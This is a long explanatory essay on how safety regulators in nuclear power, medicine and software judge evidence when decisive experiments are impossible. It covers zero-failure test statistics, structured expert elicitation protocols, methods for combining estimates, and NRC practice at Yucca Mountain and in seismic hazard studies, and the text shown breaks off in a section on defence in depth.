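# What Counts as Adequate Evidence for Safety Regulation When Experiments Are Impossible

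## Why can some risks not be tested before a decision is due?

Safety regulators decide whether people may build, sell or use something dangerous, and on what conditions. Nuclear regulators license reactors, medicines agencies approve drugs, and environmental agencies set limits on pollutants. Where they can, they base the decision on an experiment. A manufacturer crashes a car into a wall, or a drug company gives some patients a medicine and others a placebo, and the agency examines the results. For some risks, nobody can run such an experiment or finish it in time. The agency then has to rely on other evidence, much of it the reasoned opinion of specialists, and someone has to decide how much is enough. People working in nuclear power and toxicology have faced this problem for decades, and governments now face it again with artificial intelligence (AI).

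### Five obstacles to an experiment

Some events are too rare to test for before a decision is due. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the example of a catastrophic reactor accident, with a calculated probability of perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. He wrote that measuring such a rate directly would require building something like 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. At the calculated rate, those reactors would have about one accident in that time.

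Other effects appear only long after a decision is due. The US Department of Energy planned to bury spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and to get a licence it had to predict how the site would hold the waste for thousands of years. In *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, guidance from the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) noted that no validated theory exists for predictions over that length of time.

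Ethics rules out some experiments that would be quick and informative. Researchers could in principle irradiate women of child-bearing age and count the mutations in their children. They use mice instead, but Weinberg warned of serious difficulties in applying the results to people.

Some risks cannot be tested realistically because the test could cause the accident it was meant to study. Weinberg reported general agreement that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless other counter-measures prevented it. Engineers can test rods one at a time, but testing the whole sequence in a working plant would risk that catastrophe. Qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together.

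Finally, a system may behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory tests would not have revealed the difference, which researchers found by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

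Several of these obstacles can apply to the same hazard, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, running more trials makes rare failures easier to observe, but it doesn't help if a car is programmed to detect the trial and behave differently during it.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Rarity is the obstacle that yields most readily to calculation. Suppose that every trial of some device has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, and that no trial influences another. One trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures wants to rule out any *p* so large that a clean record would have been a surprise. By convention, a surprise is something with at most a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

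(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in a thousand uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, the tester needs about three million. In general, the test requires about 3/*p* trials, where *p* is the failure rate to be ruled out. That rises to about 4.6/*p* for 99% confidence, or to about 4.7/*p* for 95% confidence if one trial fails.

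Doctors use the same formula in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 3%.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that "95% confidence" here means that a system worse than the claimed limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe, a conclusion that also requires an estimate of how likely the system was to be safe before testing.

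### What "representative" assumes

The formula holds only if the trials come from the same mix of conditions that the device will meet in service. The failure probability must also stay constant, so old tests may no longer reflect the risk after a software update or a change of users. Someone must also recognise each failure when it happens. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that when a car's safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary. They found that records which count failures without giving their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

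The required number of trials depends most on whether the trials are independent. Software failures can cluster, because a run of similar inputs may all hit the same fault. Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. Their model implies that when failures cluster, roughly 3/((1 − λ)*p*) trials are needed. With λ at 0.9, the three million trials become thirty million. If λ is 1, the system either always works or always fails, so a million passes provide no more information than one. No tester can be certain which case applies. Salako and Zhao applied the model to the safety-protection system of a nuclear plant and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore argues that an assessor who sees no failures needs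 further evidence to rule out the more pessimistic explanations, although a few failures during testing can sometimes help.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into these limits when computers began controlling aircraft and industrial plants. Requirements for such systems had settled at failure probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate this reliability by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing a single copy would take about 1.14 million years to reach the first expected failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. Stopping at one failure would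 also leave a large chance of drawing the wrong conclusion, so an adequate test would take even longer.

Extrapolating from a program's debugging record may not shorten the testing needed. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended the trend to the level a flight-control system would need, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The trend line reached that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

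Redundancy looked more promising. Three teams would write the same program separately, and the computer would go with the majority. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Even a cleaner experiment could not settle whether failures are independent at the level of reliability required. A joint error that occurs once in ten million hours would most likely stay hidden through a century of testing, and it could still make the system hundreds of times less reliable than calculated.

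Butler and Finelli limit their pessimistic result to systems that act continuously in real time, whose operation testers cannot speed up. By contrast, a system that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, needs only about 1.3 years of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian route, which treats the unknown failure rate as something about which the tester holds degrees of belief. If she starts with no opinion, counting every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for *t* hours without a failure, her probability that it will survive another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). When *s* equals *t*, that probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and even odds on a billion hours require about a billion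 hours of observation. Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but states elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

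Testers already know something about the software before they begin, such as who wrote it, how carefully they analysed the code and how it has performed elsewhere. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to combine such knowledge with a failure-free test record and draw the least favourable conclusion consistent with both. This can make a feasible test worth running, but the strength of the conclusion then depends on how well the assessor judged the earlier evidence. The problem also persists in newer fields. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for assessing machine-learning components, still describes mileage alone as an impractical way to prove that self-driving cars avoid rare catastrophes.

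### Weinberg's mice

A single failure is enough to notice, but a pollutant that slightly raises the rate of something already common is much harder to detect. Weinberg's best-known example is radiation. High-dose experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg calculated that testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%. The geneticist William Russell used over 2 million mice in his radiation studies, and according to a Cato Institute article, nobody is likely to approach that scale again.

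The number of mice is so large because the experimenter must distinguish a small increase in mutations from chance variation in the ordinary rate. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the increase, so a dose 30 times higher cuts the number of mice by a factor of about 900. This roughly agrees with Weinberg's own figure of 10 million mice for a dose of five rem.

Weinberg proposed the name "trans-scientific" for questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". The mice and the reactor accident belong here because they are questions of fact whose answers are too expensive to find. He also used the term for the behaviour of individual people and for choices of value, where the obstacle is not cost. The border between science and trans-science can move. Reactor builders learned to cut emissions to a hundredth or less of the original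 limit, and the dispute over that limit lost much of its point, although nobody had measured the effect. Weinberg wanted scientists to answer everything they could about the remaining questions and then say openly where their knowledge stopped. He complained that neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation had been willing to do so.

### Judgement, and who has to prove what

When regulators cannot run an experiment, they turn to expert judgement. This is a specialist's reasoned opinion on a technical question, whether or not anyone gathered it formally. Scientists also use it in ordinary research, when they choose an equation or interpret an ambiguous result. Kotra and colleagues stress that expert judgement brings together scattered and often conflicting information but does not create new knowledge.

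Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities with stated uncertainty. For instance, if geologists have data from only a few boreholes, several experts might each give a range of values for how easily water moves through the rock, with a probability for each part of the range. In peer review, independent specialists assess the methods and conclusions of existing work, which may itself be an elicitation.

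An evidentiary standard sets what kind and strength of evidence is enough for a decision. In the reactor licensing that Weinberg described, a board had to find "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not endanger public health and safety. The burden of proof, which is the duty to supply the evidence, lay with the company that wanted the licence. Under other laws it lies with the agency that wants to impose a restriction. When nobody can run the decisive experiment, who carries the burden can determine the outcome, because that party may be unable to meet it.

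### Waiting is also a decision

The law seldom lets an agency wait until the science is settled. In a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg called this the regulator's dilemma: the statute calls for a regulation that science can hardly help to write. Delay also has consequences. It keeps a product off the market if the product needs permission before sale, and leaves it on the market if it may be sold until someone objects.

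An agency can err by restricting something harmless or by failing to act against something dangerous. Engineers who test equipment face similar risks, which they call the producer's risk, that a good system fails the test, and the consumer's risk, that a bad one passes. With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter rule against one error makes the other more likely.

A simple calculation shows how the two trade off. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, *A* the cost of acting needlessly and *B* the cost of failing to act when action would have prevented the harm. Acting has the lower expected cost when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*A*, that is, when

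*q* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If a missed danger does 19 times as much harm as a needless restriction, a 5% probability of danger justifies acting. An agency that waits until it is 95% sure behaves as though the needless restriction were 19 times worse. People who favour early action can fairly say that demanding near-certainty is not scientifically neutral. Their opponents can answer that the estimated harm from a missed danger is often a guess, and that a large enough guess will justify any restriction. A needless restriction can also lead to deaths if the restricted product is a medicine that works.

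Cautious estimates do not solve the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, on estimating events that have not yet occurred, warns that a deliberately pessimistic upper bound can lead to bad decisions. If 300 patients have had a new operation and none has died, the 3/*n* formula gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 for the death rate. A hospital that treats this limit as the actual rate will keep using an older operation known to kill 1 in 200, even though the new one may be far safer.

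Postponing a decision makes most sense when a test result is expected and the harm in the meantime is small or reversible. A drug trial that ends next year may be worth waiting for. No test can show in time how a repository for spent nuclear fuel will behave over thousands of years, and the fuel stays in storage at the surface while the decision is postponed.

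## How is expert judgement turned into numbers a regulator can use?

A specialist may say that a reactor valve is "very unlikely" to fail. One person uses those words to mean 1 in 100 and another to mean 1 in a million, and a licensing decision can depend on the difference. Structured expert elicitation replaces such phrases with probabilities and records where each number came from.

Kotra and colleagues' guidance for Yucca Mountain divides the work into nine steps. The organisers define the objective, choose the experts, break the problem into parts and assemble the evidence. They then train the experts, elicit their judgements, give them feedback, combine the answers and document the process. Some steps can overlap or repeat. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published more general advice, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*,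 which adds a tenth step in which peer reviewers follow the project from the start, so that they can object while there is still time to change it.

### Preparing the question and the panel

The organisers first decide how they will use the answer, because that determines whom they ask and what form the questions take. Experts can each interpret "How reliable is this valve?" differently, so it is better to ask about something a person could in principle count, such as "Out of 1,000 valves of this type, how many will leak within ten years?" *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) recommends asking about simple, observable quantities like this and advises against asking directly for ratios or regression coefficients.

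Experts can misunderstand even a careful question, and NRC considers a shared understanding of the question probably the biggest challenge in elicitation. In an NRC project on human error, the panel had to estimate how likely a given condition was to cause a mistake, but several experts estimated how often the condition occurred. After the organisers had repeatedly explained the difference, one expert still answered the wrong question, and the project's leader left that expert's judgement out of the result.

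Subject-matter experts supply the judgements. Normative experts, who know probability theory and the psychology of judgement, train and question them. Generalists also take part, because they understand the wider analysis that will use the results. Kotra and colleagues want subject-matter experts who have a record of relevant work, represent a range of scientific approaches, and agree to have their names published beside their estimates. The range matters because people with the same training tend to make the same assumptions, and five experts who share a mistake provide little more information than one. Bojke and colleagues recommend at least five experts, while NRC found that workshops became hard to manage with more than six or seven.

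Experts also declare their interests in writing, to counter motivational bias, in which someone with a stake in the answer distorts it, knowingly or not. Kotra and colleagues prefer disclosure and a balanced panel to excluding everyone with a conflict of interest, which in a field as small as nuclear waste could remove the people who know most. Louis Goossens and Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology, doubt that impartial experts exist at all. They point out in *Expert judgement* that experts "have jobs, mortgages and professional reputations", and that even experts without interests would disagree about a truly uncertain question.

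The third step is to break the problem into parts. Suppose an accident requires a valve to leak, a pipe behind it to burst and the operators to miss the problem. If the probabilities are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000. The second figure must be the probability of a burst given that the valve has leaked, and the third must be conditional on both earlier failures. Otherwise the product can be badly wrong. When all the experts use the same breakdown, the organisers can see which part they disagree about. The breakdown also helps reduce availability bias, the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. An expert who remembers one spectacular burst pipe still has to consider how often the valve leaks.

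A common evidence file has a similar purpose. Without it, experts lean on the studies they remember best, and their estimates may differ only because they have read different studies. The file has to cover the full range of views, or its compilers will introduce bias. NRC advises organisers to wait until after the experts' first training session on bias before sending it, because the experts may otherwise fix on the first figures they see. It should still reach them a month before the first workshop. In a project on leaking valves, important design information arrived only about a week before the interviews.

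### Training, questioning and feedback

Training deals mainly with anchoring, which means starting from an initial number and adjusting it too little, and overconfidence, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. If an expert gives many ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Experts can check whether theirs do by answering practice questions with known answers. Trainers also explain the difference between variation and uncertainty. For example, a doctor may know that patients' survival times vary widely and still be fairly sure of the average.

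Practice helps most when it resembles the real task. One NRC project asked its panel to predict results at the 2012 Olympic Games, and several members skipped the exercise because they saw no connection with electrical faults. Another project's panel practised on probabilities far larger than the valve failure rates it then had to estimate, which were around 1 in 100 million per hour or lower. In the human-error project, some experts admitted they did not know what their very small numbers meant. After extra training, their estimates became more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

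Training cannot be relied on to remove the biases. NRC writes that very few training strategies have proved effective. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021), the full report on the project behind the health-care recommendations, lists bias warnings and training among the techniques with conflicting evidence.

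The order of the questions may help more. A normative expert and a generalist interview each subject-matter expert in private and ask everyone the same questions. They begin with the extremes, for instance asking for a value so high that the expert sees only a 1 in 100 chance that the true value exceeds it. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine that the true value turned out to be 10% or 15% higher than that, and to explain how it could have happened. If the expert finds a plausible explanation, the limit moves up. The interviewer asks about the middle of the range only after both ends are settled, because an expert who began with a best guess would tend to anchor on it and set the limits too close together.

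Afterwards the organisers show each expert a graph of the answers and what they imply. The expert may revise the answers, giving a reason for any change. Kotra and colleagues warn interviewers not to press for agreement at this point, because the purpose is to record how much uncertainty there is among informed people.

### From three answers to a curve

Interviewers usually ask experts for quantiles. An expert's 5% quantile is the value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. Goossens and Cooke typically ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and an analyst then fits a probability distribution to them.

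Suppose an expert gives 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the yearly probability that a component fails. Each value is ten times the one before, so a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, passes through all three. The distance from the middle value to the upper one is ln 10, or about 2.30. On a bell curve the 95% point lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so

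*σ* = 2.30/1.645 ≈ 1.40.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(*σ*²/2), so the mean here is about 2.7 in 100,000. This is nearly three times the expert's median estimate, because high values affect an average more than low ones. The curve also implies a 1% chance that the failure probability is above 2.6 in 10,000. That implication comes from the analyst's choice of curve rather than from anything the expert said, so the analyst should ask in the feedback session whether the expert believes it.

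Some interviewers fix the intervals and ask for the probabilities instead. The expert might receive 20 chips, each worth 5%, and distribute them among ranges of values drawn on a sheet. With either method, a smooth curve with one peak can hide an expert's belief that one of two rival theories is right. If the theories predict different values, the expert's distribution should have two peaks. NRC reports a project in which the standard curve may have hidden such cases.

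### Four protocols

Organisers can follow a ready-made protocol. The four best-known protocols differ mainly in how much the experts influence each other and who produces the final number.

| Protocol | Do experts talk to each other? | Does the group seek consensus? | How do the answers count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Yes, after individual estimates | Yes, on one distribution | The group weighs them in discussion |
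| Cooke's classical model | Not about their estimates | No | By score on questions with known answers |
| IDEA | Yes, between two private rounds | No | Usually equally, sometimes by score |
| Delphi | No, they see anonymous summaries | Often, through repeated rounds | Usually equally, as a mean or median |

Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Oakley describes in *Expert elicitation* as a package of protocols and templates. Experts first make private estimates and then discuss why they differ. In O'Hagan's *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (2023), the goal is the view of a "rational impartial observer", an imaginary person who has heard the whole discussion and has no position to defend. The experts themselves do not have to agree. The discussion can expose a faulty assumption that averaging the estimates would miss, but a forceful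 speaker can also sway the group. According to *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a systematic review, studies of patient survival typically started from SHELF but often modified it considerably.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, for one or more further rounds. This stops any one expert from dominating the others, but an expert may move towards the majority without having learned anything. Goossens and Cooke also object that the early versions asked for single values, which do not show how uncertain the experts were. Later users can avoid this by asking for ranges.

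IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Mark Burgman and colleagues in Australia designed it to combine features of the other methods. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and says how likely the range is to contain the true value. The group then sees the anonymised answers and discusses why they differ. Each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers average these, so the experts can learn from each other without having to agree.

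### Scoring the experts

Cooke's classical model checks how well experts perform before using their judgements. Along with the real questions, the experts answer "seed" questions from their field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Goossens and Cooke consider ten seed questions sufficient. The analyst then gives the experts' performance two scores.

The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's probabilities say they should. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four ranges, with probabilities *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Let *s* be the shares of true answers that actually fell into each range over *N* seed questions. The discrepancy between them is

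*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

If the expert's probabilities were right, 2*ND* would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed. A score near 1 means that the answers fit the expert's probabilities well, and a score near 0 means that so poor a fit would very rarely occur by chance.

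In a hypothetical example, two experts, Anna and Ben, each answer 20 seed questions. If they were perfectly calibrated, their four ranges would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. Anna's contain 1, 8, 10 and 1, which gives 2*ND* ≈ 0.22 and a calibration score of about 0.97. Ben's contain 5 each, so half the true answers lie outside the ranges he was 90% sure would contain them. This gives 2*ND* ≈ 20.4 and a score of about 0.00014.

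The information score measures how precise an expert's estimates are. For each question, the analyst sets a background range, and *rᵢ* is the share of it that lies in each of the expert's four ranges. If all values in the background range are treated as equally likely, the score is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), averaged over the questions. If the background range is always 0 to 100, Anna's quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, while Ben's of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76.

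An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and informativeness scores. Ben is almost eight times as informative as Anna, but he receives only about 0.1% of the total weight because his calibration is poor. Experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off receive no weight. This cut-off is part of a scoring scheme in which experts do best in the long run by stating what they really believe. The theory does not determine the cut-off's value, so the analyst picks the one that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions.

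The method gives a regulator a reason other than reputation to trust one expert over another. However, it assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. This is more plausible when both concern something like the spread of a gas cloud, which researchers can measure at one kilometre but not at fifty, than when no comparable event has ever occurred. Bojke and colleagues allow for such weighting in some health-care decisions outside health technology assessment, such as local ones, but find it difficult to see how anyone would generate the scores.

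### Three estimates and one limit

Aggregation, the combining of several estimates into one, can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly probability of a serious accident at a plant as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The regulator accepts at most 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is

(10⁻³ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷)/3 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴,

or about 3.4 in 10,000. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, is

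(10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁷)^(1/3) = 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000. The plant exceeds the limit more than threefold under one rule and meets it with a factor of ten to spare under the other.

If the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give the arithmetic mean of their estimates. With three experts, for example, there is a one-in-three chance that the accident rate is 1 in 1,000, a one-in-three chance that it is 1 in 100,000, and so on. The mean is also the right figure to use when comparing expected costs. Its supporters can add that organisers choose a varied panel so that one member may notice a danger the others have missed.

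Critics reply that the first expert alone then decides the result, since that estimate makes up 99% of the sum. In any panel of fewer than ten, one answer of 1 in 1,000 puts the average over the limit, whatever the others say. The assumption that the experts are equally likely to be right is also doubtful. NRC, citing the researcher David Keith, notes that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. That share depends on whom the organisers invited.

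The geometric mean suits estimates of rare events because people usually get these wrong by factors. An expert may be ten times too high or ten times too low, and these errors are the same size on a scale of powers of ten. On that scale, the three answers are −3, −5 and −7, and their average is −5, which corresponds to a rate of 10⁻⁵. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction on that scale, this is a sensible estimate of the true rate, and no single high answer dominates it.

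Very low answers, though, affect the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If the third expert had said 1 in 10 billion, the geometric mean would have dropped tenfold, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, even if everyone else expects an accident within the year. The choice of panel also matters here. Adding two experts who agree with the third would lower the arithmetic mean by about 40% and the geometric mean by more than 80%.

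Studies comparing the rules have not established which is best. NRC's guidance cites work by Stephen Hora, who found that geometric combination did best when experts were independent and well calibrated, but did less well relative to equal-weight averaging as either condition weakened. Real experts read the same papers and are often overconfident, which favours equal weighting. But James Hammitt and Yifan Zhang simulated pairs of well-calibrated experts and found that equal weighting did worse than four alternatives.

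For a limit on the probability of an accident, the arithmetic mean is the better choice, provided that the reasons behind the highest estimate hold up under questioning. The geometric mean instead describes a typical opinion on the panel. The regulator also needs to see the spread of the estimates. Weighted equally, the three estimates imply a one-in-three chance that the true rate is above the limit, and neither mean shows this. When experts still disagree widely, Kotra and colleagues recommend asking them to comment on each other's views and then running the safety analysis with each of their estimates.

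In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used expert judgement to estimate earthquake hazards at 69 reactor sites in the eastern United States, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, did the same for 56 of them. The two teams had essentially the same data but reached significantly different results. Reviewers traced the difference mainly to how each team had combined its experts' answers.

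Goossens and Cooke want everyone with a stake in the decision to accept the method before the experts give any answers. Someone who later rejects the result then has to explain what was wrong with the method and why they agreed to it. Full documentation makes such an argument possible. For Yucca Mountain, Kotra and colleagues asked for a record of each expert's own estimates and reasoning, kept separate from anything the analysts later did with them. They wrote that a consensus without this record would generally not be suitable to support a licence application.

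### How much evidence supports the procedure itself?

Much of this advice rests on experience and plausible argument. Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of guidelines to write a reference protocol for health care. For almost every choice of method, they found little or no empirical evidence favouring one option over another. The guidelines fully agreed on only a few points, such as breaking quantities into parts, using five to ten experts, running a pilot and asking experts for their reasons. The team accepted these as best practice, although the guidelines may agree only because their writers had read each other's work.

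The researchers also ran experiments. They showed participants simulated results of medical treatments, which let the researchers calculate what someone who had seen those data ought to believe and compare the participants' answers with it. Participants were about equally accurate whether they gave quantiles or distributed chips among fixed ranges. Participants who revised their answers after seeing a group summary, as in Delphi, were no more accurate than those who did not. The task was artificial, and the summaries left out the reasons that real experts might exchange, so the result is stronger evidence against circulating numbers alone than against discussion.

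The protocol from Bojke and colleagues recommends collecting estimates from each expert individually, fitting a curve to each expert's estimates and averaging the curves with equal weights. They chose these options partly because they are transparent and manageable for busy doctors with little training in statistics. An agency that adopts the protocol can defend its procedure as open and consistent, but it has much less basis for claiming that another reasonable protocol would have produced worse numbers.

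## When does nuclear regulation let judgement stand in for data?

Every application to build a nuclear plant contains expert judgement, which NRC staff review along with the measurements. An applicant needs a stronger reason to submit probabilities estimated by an expert panel where a reviewer would expect data.

### Four conditions and a warning

For the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Kotra and colleagues wrote down when that reason exists. They advised the Department of Energy, as the applicant, to consider formal elicitation on any matter important to showing compliance if at least one of these conditions held:

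- Nobody could reasonably obtain the data, or the analysis was impractical.
- The uncertainties were large and could affect whether the repository complied.
- More than one conceptual model fitted the available data.
- Someone had to judge whether a deliberately pessimistic assumption was pessimistic enough.

The third condition might arise if two accounts of how water moves through the rock both matched the borehole measurements but predicted different leaks in 5,000 years. The fourth concerns a common shortcut, in which an engineer who doesn't know a quantity can assume a bad-case value and show that the design still passes. Someone still has to judge that the true value will not be worse.

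Kotra and colleagues did not accept elicitation as a substitute for analysis based on adequate data if the applicant could reasonably get the data. They were particularly worried that the department would use experts as an excuse to stop collecting measurements. They had reason to worry, since by 1996 the department was planning to collect less data than before. NRC's staff had complained in 1989 that the department's plan for studying the site relied too heavily on elicitation, and they later faulted two of its elicitations. Critics also objected that the department relied almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors.

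The word "reasonably" weakens the limit, because an applicant who decides that another borehole costs too much helps create the condition that justifies asking experts instead. Kotra and colleagues left the department to compare the costs and benefits of elicitation with those of further fieldwork, so NRC checked that comparison later, when it reviewed the application.

The applicant was also to re-examine elicited results if new data could change the experts' opinions, update them where appropriate and document how. A well-run elicitation did not by itself meet the applicant's burden of proof. In a contested case, a licensing board would hear the evidence, and the staff could not predict what weight, if any, the board would give to elicited opinion compared with expert opinion obtained in another way.

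### Reasonable assurance over thousands of years

The repository rule, as it stood in 1996, required the applicant to give reasonable assurance that the repository would meet its objectives, with allowance for the time period, the hazards and the uncertainties. The Commission did not expect complete assurance, and conceded that nobody could prove, "in the ordinary sense of the word", how the barriers and the rock would perform over many centuries or millennia. It attached no percentage to "reasonable assurance".

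According to Kotra and colleagues, the Commission would have to find, at least, that the department had shown that the repository met the numerical performance limits, and that the department's analysis was convincing, with limitations the Commission understood well. The evidence could include accelerated tests, models checked against laboratory and field data, and natural analogues, such as ore deposits in which radioactive elements have moved through rock for far longer than any experiment could last.

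One objection to this standard is that it rewards ignorance, since the Commission asks for less certainty when less can be known. The numerical limit partly answers this objection, because an applicant who knows little has to report a wide range of possible outcomes, which is more likely to cross the limit. But this protection works only if the experts admit how little they know, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The Commission therefore also reserved the right to consider more than the numbers, such as whether the repository had several different barriers between the waste and the public.

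### Earthquakes and the "center, body, and range"

Reactor sites pose a similar problem, because large earthquakes are rare and the records are short. In the 1980s, two studies reached different results from nearly the same data, which led NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute to sponsor a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The current version of its method is in NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

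In a SSHAC study, a technical integration team evaluates all the relevant data, models and methods, then combines them into a set of weighted alternatives from which analysts calculate how often the ground at the site will shake with a given strength. Under strictly defined roles, a seismologist may argue for a favourite model as a "proponent", but team members must weigh every model impartially. At the first workshop, participants identify the important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents of rival models defend them against challenges. At the third, the team presents its preliminary model for criticism. Ordinary elicitation assumes that experts arrive able to answer the questions, whereas a SSHAC team is expected to learn during the project and revise its views.

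The aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distance between the distribution's upper and lower limits. NRC tells teams to leave out models they consider indefensible rather than include them with a token weight just to look open-minded. It also warns that considering only published models may produce too narrow a range, because those models may not cover everything that could happen.

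The four levels of study rise in complexity and cost from Level 1 to Level 4. All four need defined roles, objective evaluation, integration of the results, full documentation and independent peer review. The higher levels involve more people and more interaction between them, and at Level 4 the assessments may come from individual experts instead of a team. The NRC expects these larger studies to be more likely to capture the full range of views, so the choice of level depends partly on how much confidence the regulator needs.

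Peer reviewers follow the project throughout, an arrangement the NRC calls participatory review. They check that the team has considered the relevant evidence, heard the competing views and justified its choices. The study is complete only when they send the sponsor a closing letter. However, reviewers who have advised a project for years may find it hard to reject.

The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the centre, body and range. If such a test existed, the study would be unnecessary. Confidence has to come from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the reviewers' endorsement. This protects against carelessness and favouritism, but much less against an assumption that the whole profession shares.

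A company may already have bought a reactor designed to withstand a certain amount of shaking, and a team that knows this may drift towards an estimate the reactor can withstand. The NRC therefore suggests showing the team early results only relative to a baseline, so that it can see which assumptions matter without seeing the estimated level of shaking.

The NRC's general guidance of November 2024 extends the same aim to other technical questions. It treats elicited judgement as one input to a decision and lists advice on weighting experts' contributions as future work. Decision-makers must still decide case by case how much weight to give an elicited probability relative to a test result or an operating record.

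### Several barriers instead of one estimate

Defence in depth makes that choice less critical. Designers give a plant several different protections, so that the public is still safe if one fails. In a typical reactor these include the metal cladding around the fuel, the pipes and vessel that hold the cooling water, the emergency cooling system and the containment building.

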